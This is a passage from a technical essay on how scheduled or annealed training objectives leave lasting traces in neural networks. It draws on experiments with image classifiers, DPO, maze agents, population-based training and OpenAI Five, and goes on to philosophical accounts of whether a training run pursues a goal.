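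The rule assumes that the optimiser has no memory, but AdamW, a common choice for language models, keeps running averages of past gradients. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) showed that the effect of order is then generally proportional to the learning rate, not its square. Order matters in this case even if the gradients themselves stay the same. For example, if a running average keeps 90 per cent of its old value at each step, then after 16 steps the first gradient has had 81.5 per cent of its full effect and the last only 10 per cent, with the rest still to come in later steps.

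The random order of training data creates noise in comparisons between single runs. Sweeney compared two mixtures of mathematics and code on a 1-billion-parameter model, with 25 random orders of each. A comparison based on a single order changed sign 16.5 per cent of the time at the lowest of three learning rates and 43.7 per cent at the highest. Unless researchers repeat the runs, they may mistake this noise for a trace of an early objective.

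Memory also makes the bracket a poor predictor of which order is better. In an earlier paper by Sweeney, *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026), predictions based on plain gradient descent were right in only 57.1 per cent of 1,020 trials with AdamW, at 20 steps per source.

### Early evidence from image classifiers

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) had earlier found longer-lasting traces in image classifiers. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and switched weight decay on or off partway through. Weight decay is a term in the loss, so this is a simple scheduled objective.

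| Weight decay | Part of the last objective? | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Yes | 5% |
| First 100 epochs only | No | About 5% |
| From epoch 50 onwards | Yes | 7% |

In this experiment, test error depended more on whether weight decay was present early in training than on whether it was present at the end. The first and second runs had similar errors even though their last objectives differed, and the third run's error differed from the first's even though they had the same last objective. Applying weight decay for only the first 50 epochs gave almost the full benefit.

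The size of the networks' weights continued to change after the switch, so the networks had not got stuck by then. The falling learning rate is harder to rule out as an explanation. It fell by 3 per cent per epoch, so by epoch 50 it was 22 per cent of its starting value, and weight decay that began then had less opportunity to reshape the network. Golatkar and colleagues saw the same pattern when the learning rate fell in a few large steps. With a constant rate the networks did not converge, so that test was inconclusive. The timing mattered less for data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images.

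In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) used a constant learning rate and changed the data gradually. They trained networks for 1,000 epochs on altered CIFAR-10 data that slowly became normal, then for another 1,500 on the normal data. In one version, the training set started small and grew. In another, all the labels were wrong at first and the researchers corrected some after every epoch. In a third, the wrong labels also changed at random from one epoch to the next.

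All three kinds of network ended with nearly the same accuracy on the training images as a network trained normally throughout. Their test accuracy was clearly lower and had levelled off, so 1,500 epochs of normal training had not raised it to the normal network's level. The training included weight decay, which would eventually erase the trace in the two-parameter example.

Igl and colleagues suggest that a network tends to reuse features it has already learned, or "legacy features", if they are good enough for the new data, even when better ones exist. They tested this by training networks on data with a fixed share of altered examples, then switching to normal data. Before the switch, they measured how accurately a simple classifier could label normal images using each network's existing features. When those features were almost useless, giving about 30 per cent accuracy, the network later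 did nearly as well as one trained normally. When they were moderately useful, giving around 60 per cent, final performance was markedly worse. If early training had simply made the networks less able to learn, those with the least useful features should have done badly too.

They also trained a new network to copy the old one's answers on the training images, without using the true labels. The copy regained normal test accuracy. The old network's answers on the training images were therefore good enough to learn from, and the damage was in how it processed other images. Igl and colleagues used this as a remedy in reinforcement learning, periodically replacing the policy with a new network that learns to imitate it. This improved performance on unfamiliar levels of several video games. The weight on imitation falls linearly to zero during each replacement, so their method also trains with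 a changing objective.

### Two routes to the same DPO coefficient

A more recent experiment changed the coefficient in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on pairs of answers, one of which people prefer to the other. DPO uses the same log ratio as the KL penalty, and makes it larger for the preferred answer than for the rejected one by minimising

−log σ(β × (log ratio of preferred answer − log ratio of rejected answer)),

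where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained Mistral-7B along two paths that ended at β = 0.01. One path used that value for 200 steps, and the other used 0.02 for 200 steps and then 0.01 for another 200. The scores below, averaged over five random seeds, compare the log probabilities of right and wrong answers. A positive score means the model gives the right answer a higher probability.

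| Test | 0.01 throughout | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Following a format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen calls this hysteresis, a term from physics for a state that depends on a system's history, and concludes that starting with a high coefficient and lowering it is unsafe. But the second path also had twice as many steps. Without a run of 400 steps at 0.01, we can't tell whether the higher coefficient or the extra training caused the harm. The tests are also small, with only three logic questions, and a second statistical test of the difference in logic performance gave a p-value of 0.0625.

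The interpretation of β is another difficulty. Pollanen reads a larger β as more pressure to satisfy the preferences, because β multiplies the preference term. In the standard derivation, however, β weights a KL penalty, so a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference policy. By the earlier formula for the best policy, a reward difference of 1 corresponds to a gap of 100 in the log ratios at β = 0.01, but only 50 at β = 0.02. On this reading, the second path began with a strong penalty and then weakened it.

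Pollanen's reading has some basis early in training, when the log ratios are still near zero and the gradient is proportional to β. The paper also suggests that the KL effect may dominate at higher values, which fits the standard reading. The experiment is evidence that two runs with the same final coefficient can end with different abilities, but weak evidence about why.

### Maze agents with one goal or two

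Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a network continues to pursue something that an earlier stage rewarded, which none of the experiments above did. Their agents move around mazes of 8 by 8 squares, which they see as pictures. Reaching a goal object in the maze gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while every other step gives a penalty of 0.1. Otherwise, the episode ends after 200 steps.

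Each stage of training used a single goal object, such as a red cross, but the maze was new each time. The 12 possible goals combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red or black goals. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. They trained a further 190 agents with a second object in the maze, a distractor that did not affect the reward.

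After training, each agent faced mazes with two objects. The test added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairs. For every pair, Brown and Young ran 100 episodes and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither. Most of these choices had no equivalent in training. For instance, an agent trained only on red crosses had never had a reason to choose between a blue ring and a green plus.

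To check whether each agent's choices in these mazes followed a consistent ranking, Brown and Young gave each of the 24 objects a score for each agent, using the Elo system from chess. In this system, the probability of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a probability of 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 points to 91 per cent. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the 276 pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73 per cent of cases, so the 24 scores summarise most of an agent's choices.

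Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects with a given colour or shape to find out what the agents had learned to pursue. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses of any colour, but an agent trained on a red diamond went mainly for red objects.

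The agents trained in two stages tended to keep preferences from their first goal. One agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross. At the end it pursued crosses, but it also retained a strong preference for blue objects and for diamonds, which an agent trained only on the cross did not have. On average across the two-stage agents, a colour or shape that appeared only in the first goal had a much higher final score than in otherwise similar runs where a different colour or shape replaced it.

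When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also affected what the agent learned in the second. An agent whose goal changed from a red diamond to a red cross ended with a stronger preference for red. But its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already find the new goal by going to red objects, so learning the shape would have raised its reward less. In some such runs, the agent's reward did not drop when the goal changed.

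The order of the goals mattered when they shared a feature. Crosses often scored much lower when the cross was the second goal than when it was the first. When the goals had nothing in common, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order, although preferences from the first stage persisted.

### A model of how the preferences form

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simplified model of training that they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, one for each colour and shape in the tests. An object's value v depends on its features and these numbers. In the model, if an object is alone in a maze, the agent reaches it with probability σ(v).

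The model then simulates training, which increases the sum of the probability of reaching the goal and an entropy bonus with temperature τ. The gradient is proportional to 1 − τv, where v is the value of the goal, so v rises until it equals 1/τ. For agents trained in two stages, the second simulation starts with the hidden numbers from the end of the first.

The geometry is the same as in the two-parameter example. Take the simplest version, where every feature has its own number, all features are equally easy to learn, the numbers start at zero and τ is 1. An object's value is then the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and each stage only requires this sum to reach 1 for the current goal. Any shortfall is split equally between the two features. The results of training to convergence are:

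| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the third row, red is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, so only another 0.5 remains to be learned for the red cross, and red and cross share it equally. This small calculation reproduces the main findings: values from the first stage persist, a shared feature becomes stronger, the new feature gains less than it would have gained alone, and the order matters only if the goals have a feature in common.

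In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted these relationships to the agents' choices, using 57 parameters shared by all 298 agents. In the fitted model, when training raises the value of a red cross, about two thirds of the increase comes from its shape, compared with about 87 per cent for a black cross. The fitted temperature is 0.698, so fully trained agents in the model reach a lone goal about 81 per cent of the time.

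To find out how much the history mattered, they compared the full model with two restricted versions, one that ignored the order of the stages and one that used only the last stage. The errors in the table are average KL divergences between the agents' actual choices and the predicted ones, so lower is better. The last column leaves out near-ties.

| Model | Error, fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents | Preferences predicted correctly |
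|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Order ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77.3% |

Predictions from the last objective alone were clearly worse, so that objective does not by itself determine what these agents pursue. The order of the goals made little difference overall, though it had a strong effect for some pairs. Knowing which goals an agent had trained on was usually enough to predict its choices. The middle column shows a harder test, in which the model was fitted only to agents trained in one stage and then had to predict agents trained in two. The full model still did best, and its advantage over the version that ignores order was larger in this test.

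The full model could be improved, since its error is 0.151, compared with 0.092 for scores fitted separately to each agent's own choices. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, although the large number of similar runs partly makes up for this. They also used only one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one type of maze.

The design of the second stage probably helped the old preferences survive. In the runs without distractors, the mazes contained only the new goal, so an agent lost nothing by continuing to favour blue diamonds. In the model, training lowers a distractor's value, and lowers it more when the agent is more likely to go to it. The model therefore predicts that the preference for the old goal would weaken if that goal appeared as a distractor in the second stage, so old preferences should last longest when later training gives the agent no chance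 to act on them.

### Would gradual annealing leave the same traces?

Brown and Young switched abruptly from one goal to another. They also list only one value for the entropy coefficient, 0.01, so their experiment does not measure the effect of annealing an entropy bonus. A gradual change might leave a weaker trace, because the network has more time to adjust.

The opposite can happen in the two-parameter example. Let the last objective again be ½(x + y − 1)², and the early objective be ½(x − 3)². If training switches abruptly from the early objective to the last, it goes from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (2, −1). Suppose instead that both terms are present from the start, and the weight on the early one falls slowly to zero. For any positive weight, the only minimum is (3, −2), where both terms are zero. If the weight falls slowly enough, training reaches that point and stays there.

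| Schedule | End point | x − y |
|---|---|---|
| Last objective only | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| Abrupt switch | (2, −1) | 3 |
| Slow annealing | (3, −2) | 5 |

Slow annealing leaves the largest trace here, for the same reason that a vanishing entropy bonus can select one of several equally good policies. If the weight fell very quickly, the run would end close to (0.5, 0.5). If the last objective had only one minimum, all three schedules would reach it, given enough time.

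Whether an earlier objective leaves a trace also depends on what the schedule changes. In Brown and Young's model, lowering the temperature while the goal stays the same leaves no trace. Without distractors, the hidden numbers always move along the same line for a given goal, and they stop where the goal's value is 1/τ for the current temperature. A run that lowers τ from 1 to 0.5 therefore ends in the same place as a run that keeps τ at 0.5 throughout, if both converge. Changing the goal moves the numbers along a different line, so some of the earlier movement remains. This suggests that a temporary reward for reaching particular objects or places is more likely to leave a preference behind than a temporary bonus for randomness. But the model does not include exploration, and in a real run an entropy bonus affects which parts of the environment the agent learns about.

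The experiment by Igl and colleagues is the closest of these to a smooth schedule. They changed the data a little after each epoch for 1,000 epochs, and the effect was still there 1,500 epochs after the change ended. So a gradual transition does not guarantee that a network will lose what it learned earlier. However, they changed the images and labels rather than the weight on a bonus, and they measured accuracy rather than what an agent pursues.

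There is less evidence for annealed coefficients in language models. The advantage that Kakkar and colleagues found for an early KL penalty could be a lasting difference between two solutions, or the run without the penalty could have been further behind when training stopped. A direct test would be to train maze agents on the same last objective after lowering an early reward at several different speeds, with several random seeds for each speed, and then offer them the same pairs of objects. The last stage would also have to run long enough to show whether the preferences fade.

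## Is there one fixed objective behind the schedule?

A training run can use several losses in turn and still serve a single purpose. If there is one fixed objective behind a schedule, it might be the total loss over the whole run or the score someone used to choose the schedule.

### Adding up the losses

Any schedule can be written as one fixed loss, L(x, t), of the parameters x and training time t, just as a count bonus is a fixed function of state and visit count. But training does not generally minimise the sum of this loss over all the steps of the run.

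Suppose a model has one parameter, x, which starts at 0 and can move by at most 0.5 in each of two steps. The loss after the first step is ½x², and the loss after the second is ½(x − 1)². The best moves depend on what one wants to minimise:

| What to minimise | x after each step | First loss | Second loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss as it comes | 0, then 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| The sum | 0.25, then 0.75 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 | 0.0625 |
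| Only the last loss | 0.5, then 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 follows the first row. The first loss has zero slope at 0, so x stays there. The second loss has a slope of −1 at that point, so x then moves to 0.5. To minimise the sum, x would have to leave the minimum of the first loss before the second loss applied. A gradient step cannot do this, because it depends only on the slope of the current loss.

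The sum is often not what designers want either. The first and third rows have the same sum, but a designer who cares only about the finished model would much prefer the third.

Online optimisation, the mathematical study of decisions under changing losses, measures such shortfalls as regret. Static regret compares the total loss with that of the best single value of x. Here that value is 0.5, with a total of 0.25, so all three rows do better. Dynamic regret compares the total with that of a target that jumps to the minimum of each new loss, which is 0 here. The dynamic regret is therefore 0.125 for the step-by-step minimiser and 0.0625 for the planner. (In the usual version of the problem, the learner has to choose x before it sees the loss, which is harder.)

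The gap shrinks if the schedule is slow. Let the loss be ½(x − c)², where the target c moves steadily from 0 to 1, and let the learning rate be 0.1. Then x eventually lags behind the target by nine times the distance the target moves per step. The total loss is about 0.35 if the move takes 100 steps, and about 0.004 if it takes 10,000. Ordinary training can therefore come close to the smallest possible total loss without planning if the schedule is slow enough. This depends on the loss having a single minimum that moves smoothly. If there are several minima, a planner might move to a better one early, while gradient descent stays near its current one.

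### When does the rewriting explain anything?

For any training run, we can construct a fixed function of parameters and time that the run minimises. If we record the parameters at each step and define the loss at time t as the squared distance from the values recorded at t, the run minimises this loss perfectly. The same construction works for a run whose parameters change at random, so the existence of such a function is not evidence of a single objective.

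The function explains a training run only if it is simpler than the record of the run and predicts what would happen if conditions changed. The formula for an annealed entropy bonus meets both requirements. If someone disturbed the parameters halfway through, the formula would predict roughly where training would take them next. But that prediction needs only the current loss. The sum of the losses over the schedule adds something only if changing a later part of the schedule would alter what happens earlier.

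Suppose the second loss in the example were ½(x + 1)², with its minimum at −1. The planner would then start by moving to −0.25 instead of 0.25, but gradient descent would stay at 0 in both cases. By this test, the sum does not explain what ordinary training does.

A policy can learn to give up a reward now for a larger one later in the episode, because the return adds up the rewards. This foresight concerns what will happen in the environment, but the gradient steps that train the policy don't depend on how the reward formula will change later in training.

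### The score that picks the schedule

Foresight can also come from the person or search procedure that chooses the schedule. The outer objective is the score used to make that choice. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, defined the best schedule as the one whose final network gets the highest evaluation. This evaluation can differ from every training loss. For machine translation, they used BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations and which gradient descent usually cannot optimise directly.

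The toy example in "Population Based Training of Neural Networks" has an outer objective of 1.2 − (a² + b²), which is highest when a and b are both 0. Each of the two initial training objectives counts only one of these numbers. Starting from a = b = 0.9, training on either alone ends with an outer score of about 0.4. Population-based training runs both in parallel. Every four steps, the weaker run copies the better run's position and slightly changes its own training objective. This reaches the optimum, even though neither run started out training on the outer objective.

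The full method works the same way with dozens of neural networks. It copies the parameters and settings of strong networks into weak ones, then changes the copied settings at random. On four Atari video games, the settings included the weights on an entropy bonus and on an internal reward, which is given to one part of the network for following goals set by another part. Because these weights could change during training, the search produced scheduled objectives. Its best agents averaged 181 per cent of human performance, compared with 147 per cent for those from a random search over fixed settings.

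Another approach is to adjust the training objective by gradient descent. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) does this for settings such as the discount factor. It updates the policy on one batch of experience, then measures the result on a later batch with a fixed discount factor. The update is a differentiable function of the settings, so the chain rule gives the effect that a small change in them would have had on the result.

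An objective chosen in this way does not have to resemble the outer one. Suppose the outer loss is ½(x − 1)² and the training loss is ½(x − c)², where the search can choose c. If x is 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, one training step moves x to 0.1c, so the best choice of c is 10. Once x has reached 1, the best choice is 1. The first training target is far from the real one because the search selects c only by the outer loss after the step.

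*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, a 2020 paper, goes further with FRODO, an algorithm in which a neural network computes the targets for the agent's updates and is itself trained during the run.

### A search can be short-sighted too

Population-based training has an outer objective but does not necessarily optimise it, because it picks the runs that are ahead at each checkpoint and never compares complete schedules. It repeats the mistake of the step-by-step minimiser, this time in choosing between runs.

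Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, measured the loss in performance on five simulated walking and running tasks. Each method trained 32 agents with different learning rates and entropy bonuses. After every million steps, population-based training replaced the worst quarter of the agents with altered copies of the best quarter. Random search never changed an agent's settings. The new method, shown in the last column, splits the agents into four groups, with selection every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps, and lets successful agents spread between groups. The scores are for the best agent after a billion steps, averaged over the middle half of seven repeats.

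| Task | Random search | Population-based training | Several selection frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

On four of the five tasks, the best of 32 fixed objectives beat the schedules that population-based training found. Lowering the learning rate or the entropy bonus usually brings a quick gain, so frequent selection favours it, and the agents then stop exploring. In Humanoid they can get stuck with a poor gait, such as running on one leg. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) had described a similar problem, in which schedules tuned over a short horizon lowered the learning rate far too quickly.

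The ranking also depends on when one measures the score. On Walker2D, population-based training led random search by 3,822 to 3,309 after 50 million steps, but it fell behind much later in the run. An outer objective of "the best score" must therefore also specify the length of the run.

### Learned objectives that include the time

Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained neural networks to serve as objectives for reinforcement learning. These networks took the fraction of training that had elapsed as an input, but the agent's policy did not.

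One way to improve a learned objective is to use evolution strategies. This method makes copies of the objective with small random changes, trains an agent from start to finish under each copy, and moves the objective's parameters towards the copies whose agents did best. The outer objective is the return of the finished agent, so a poor score early in training doesn't matter if the final policy is good.

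One of the two learned objectives, TA-LPO, replaces the part of PPO that limits how far an update can change the policy. Jackson and colleagues trained it on a single game, a simplified version of Space Invaders, then tested it on sets of simplified video games and simulated robots. Over three random seeds, it outperformed both PPO and a learned objective without the time input on a wide range of tasks, though it often overtook PPO only towards the end of training.

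During training, the learned objective changes from what the researchers call optimism to pessimism. Early on, it keeps raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, without the usual limit, and it raises the probability of bad actions that have already become much less likely. At the end, it lowers the probability of bad actions without limit, and it also lowers the probability of good actions that have become much more likely. Jackson and colleagues interpret this as raising entropy at first and lowering it later. Nobody programmed this schedule, but it resembles the annealing that engineers set by hand.

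The other objective, TA-LPG, also receives the total length of the run. It trained on small grid worlds with runs of different lengths. On new grid worlds, it produced better final policies than the version without time inputs at every length tested. On one task with sparse rewards, it reached the best performance in an eighth of the steps.

Its training curves show the foresight that ordinary training lacks. At a given step, an agent in a longer run typically performs worse than one in a shorter run, but it ends up performing better. Its entropy also falls more slowly. Changing the end of the run therefore changes what happens near the beginning, as it would for the planner. Each gradient step still follows only the current slope, but the search has shaped the objective so that those steps prepare for later ones. Here, a single function of experience and time does explain something, because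 it predicts how a longer run would change training.

Jackson and colleagues also trained TA-LPG with meta-gradients, which measured an objective's effect over only a short window of updates. The resulting objective gave lower returns at every run length and did not consistently adapt to the length of the run. Access to a clock was not enough without a search that evaluated each objective by its results at the end of the run.

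It is unclear how far this result extends to other searches. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes that researchers have often compared learned algorithms with handcrafted ones but seldom compared different ways of learning them. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) applies a learned schedule to the training method itself, using a policy to choose which optimiser to run and for how long. This need not change the objective.

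### Searching for schedules in language models

Researchers have also begun to use these searches for language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, trained groups of eight models in parallel. In the main test, on logic puzzles, the models had 4 billion parameters and the outer objective was accuracy on a separate set of 229 puzzles. If a model was somewhat behind the best one, its settings were changed at random, and if it was far behind, it had its weights replaced with those of a stronger one. The settings included a choice between two losses, so a model could switch losses partway through training.

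A schedule emerged that nobody had planned. The learning rate rose early and later fell, and the number of answers sampled per puzzle tended to grow. The models did not settle on one loss, and both remained in use throughout. Average accuracy on test puzzles, in per cent over the last fifth of training, was:

| Method | Well-tuned starting settings | Poor starting settings |
|---|---|---|
| Eight independent runs | 75.4 | 40.9 |
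| Copying strong models, settings fixed | 77.7 | 70.1 |
| Copying strong models and changing settings | 77.6 | 76.4 |

When the settings were well tuned, changing them added no benefit beyond that of copying, so the gain came from abandoning weak runs rather than from a better schedule. With poor settings, copying alone added 29 points and changing the settings added another 6. Good results from a population are therefore not enough to show that its schedule serves the outer objective well.

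In another test, Xu and colleagues combined the final settings of a population into one configuration and used it from the start in eight new runs. These runs did better than the original independent runs but worse than the population, so the final settings accounted for only part of the population's success.

The finished model in such a population may have inherited its weights from several learners, each trained on its own sequence of losses. "The run" could then mean one learner's training, the line of ancestors behind the best model, or the whole population. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes training at the level of the whole population. It models very large populations by how their distribution of settings changes, so that performance no longer depends on how a single run turns out.

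### How people set the schedule for OpenAI Five

Training OpenAI Five was too expensive for anyone to search over whole schedules. The main run lasted ten months, from June 2018 to April 2019, and the system beat the world champions at Dota 2 shortly before the run ended. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stated their aim as finding the policy most likely to beat professional players.

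Training maximised a different quantity, which included 5 points for a win and rewards for things like collecting gold, gaining experience and damaging enemy buildings. In a small test with a reward only for the result, the system still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but it needed far more training.

A chance discovery showed that the reward was an imperfect measure of the aim, which was to win games. While investigating a fault, a team member replaced 128 of the network's learned parameters with zeros. The altered network won about 55 per cent of its games against the original. The engineers believe training had not found this improvement because the change left the reward roughly the same.

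The reward also had a setting called team spirit, which controls how far the five heroes on a team share their rewards. With team spirit τ, each hero receives

(1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average reward.

If one hero earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing, that hero receives 0.76 at a team spirit of 0.3 and 0.36 at 0.8. At 1, every hero receives 0.2. The designers ultimately wanted a team spirit of 1, because the team wins or loses together. They started lower because each hero could then learn more easily which of its own actions had led to reward.

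During the main run, the engineers changed the settings when they saw performance plateau, keeping some changes and reversing others. They could not test alternatives in separate runs of that size, and they don't claim the settings were optimal. Before a tournament in August 2018, they tried several learning rates in quick succession, hoping for a sudden improvement, and the system lost both its games. They later concluded that human intuition under time pressure is a poor way to choose such settings.

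In May 2019 they started a second run, called Rerun, which used the final version of the game and the network from the beginning. Its schedule was simpler, and they planned it in advance from what they had learned. Each change took one or two days to complete. On the skill rating, random play scores 0, and the version that beat the world champions scored 254.

| Day | Skill rating | Settings |
|---|---|---|
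| 0 | 0 | Team spirit 0.3, reward horizon 180 seconds, entropy coefficient 0.01, learning rate 0.00005 |
| 13 | 210 | Team spirit starts to rise to 0.8 |
| 20 | 232 | Reward horizon starts to rise to 360 seconds |
| 33 | 245 | Entropy coefficient starts to fall to 0.001 |
| 42 | 258 | Learning rate starts to fall to 0.000005 |

The reward horizon is the length of game time over which future rewards carry substantial weight, and it sets the discount factor. The first three changes therefore altered the objective, while the last altered only the step size.

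The plan's later steps were a team spirit of 1, a horizon of 840 seconds and an even lower learning rate, but Rerun never reached them. After about two months, it was winning more than 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The engineers stopped there because they had wanted to check that they could reproduce that level of play.

Rerun's last objective thus had a team spirit of 0.8, although the designers wanted 1 and had planned to reach it. The run ended because of a comparison with an earlier system, which was not part of any loss. The engineers believed that further training would have improved the policy. Anyone who inferred the designers' aim from the last objective would wrongly conclude that they wanted each hero to put some weight on its own reward.

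### Does the outer objective belong to the run?

Two runs could have the same code, data, random seed and schedule, even if engineers chose the schedule for one by comparing its final score with those of a thousand others, and somebody typed it in for the other without testing anything. Every gradient step would be identical, and so would the finished networks. The outer objective explains why the engineers used this schedule, but it doesn't affect training once it begins. In this case, the objective belongs to the engineers and their search. One could still argue that a history of selection gives the run a goal, but that depends on a theory of agency.

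The same reasoning applies to the learned objectives of Jackson and colleagues. Their search used the final return, but training a new agent with the finished objective doesn't require calculating that return. Population-based training is different because the score determines which weights survive during training. This outer objective is part of the process that produces the final network if the run is defined as the whole population, but it acts on the run from outside if the run is defined as a single learner's gradient steps.

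If nobody compared schedules, there is no outer objective in this sense, because the designers have not used their aim to choose between schedules. OpenAI Five is close to this case, though Berner and colleagues ran some partial tests. Very early in training, a team spirit of 0 worked best, but values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. An already skilled agent won more games after further training with a longer horizon. These results support the direction of the changes, but not their timing or the schedule as a whole. Rerun did better than the original with about a fifth of the computation, but it also had the final game and network from the start, so this was not a fair test of its schedule.

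In the original run, the team added heroes, items and actions as each became ready, without trying to design a good curriculum. The order still mattered in at least one case. The original run added an item called Divine Rapier only after team spirit had reached 1. When Rerun included it from the start, the agents could begin to use it in a way that made them worse. The engineers suspect that the item made individual rewards too erratic to learn from at lower values of team spirit, but they had not chosen the order for that reason.

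Even when engineers do compare schedules, it is hard to tell from a small comparison which score they were trying to improve. If they try two schedules and keep the one with the higher final accuracy, that schedule might also have been better on speed, stability or cost. The engineers know they chose it for accuracy, but nobody else could tell that from the schedule alone.

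## Does a scheduled run count as pursuing a goal?

Whether an outer objective belongs to a training run, or only to the people behind it, depends on what it means to have a goal. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use different standards, and a scheduled run can have a goal by one but not by another.

We can compare the standards on a single run of the earlier program, which chooses among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. Its temperature falls steadily from 1 to 0, slowly enough for the policy to stay close to the best one at each stage. The designers care only about reward.

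### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the "intentional strategy", in which we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires amounts to being reliably predictable in this way.

Almost anything would count as pursuing a goal if a story made up afterwards were enough. Dennett imagines someone claiming that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but we already knew it would, so the story doesn't help us predict what it will do.

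Saying that a training process wants a higher score adds little for anyone who has read the code and knows that each step tends to raise the current objective. In that respect, the process can look like the lectern. It differs in that we can predict that runs with different random seeds will end with similar behaviour, even though nobody can work out in advance how billions of parameters will move. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict from physics alone exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move while ordering 500 shares of General Motors. They would miss something real if they did not see that many other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Likewise, many different paths through the parameters lead to similar trained behaviour.

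If we interpret the annealed run as pursuing only reward, we can predict the final policy but not the policies midway through training, which still give up some reward for variety. We can predict the whole path by interpreting the run as pursuing reward plus entropy, with the entropy weighted by the current temperature. Dennett prefers the most predictive interpretation, which favours including entropy, though reward alone works equally well for anyone who only cares about the finished policy. Adding foresight makes the predictions worse, because ordinary gradient descent does not prepare for later losses as the planner did in the earlier two-step example.

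We can often explain how a model behaves under a curriculum without supposing that its desires change. If a model practises one-step arithmetic problems and then five-step ones, we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it always aims to answer correctly and becomes more skilled. This fails when the examples conflict. We can't use a constant desire to predict that a model will move to 1 while it trains on the first target and then to 3 when it trains on the second.

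The best interpretation of a fading curiosity reward depends on what the policy can observe. When Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave false visit counts to policies trained with visit counts, the policies went to the one square marked as unvisited. We would expect this from a steady preference for unfamiliar places, but not from a separate, fading attraction to each square. A policy without counts or memory can't tell familiar places from new ones, so a preference for novelty predicts its behaviour poorly, even if it was trained with the same bonus.

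The strategy also works on Brown and Young's maze agents, whose choices largely followed consistent preferences. The trained agents therefore had something like goals in Dennett's sense, but those goals did not match the objective of any one stage of training.

Dennett does not expect every case to have an answer. Two interpretations of the same behaviour may be about equally good. When someone holds contradictory beliefs or deceives themselves, he thinks there may be no fact about exactly what they believe or want. A policy partway through a rapid change of objective could be similar.

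### Returning to a target after a disturbance

*The ground of optimization*, a 2020 essay by Alex Flint, defines optimisation without referring to beliefs or desires. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger region, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way.

Flint's main example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct it, but only if the new value is within the basin. Overwriting the estimate with −1 leads to −1.414, which is also a minimum. With the step size in the essay, a value of 30 makes each step overshoot by more than the last. Moving billiard balls are a negative example. They always come to rest, but displacing one of them changes the final arrangement.

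The annealed run is an optimising system in this sense. If someone changes the policy early on, the run still ends with a policy that almost always takes the first action. Where several policies are equally good, a disturbance may change which one the run reaches. Flint allows for this, since a tree that loses a branch ends up a different shape but still grows to its full size.

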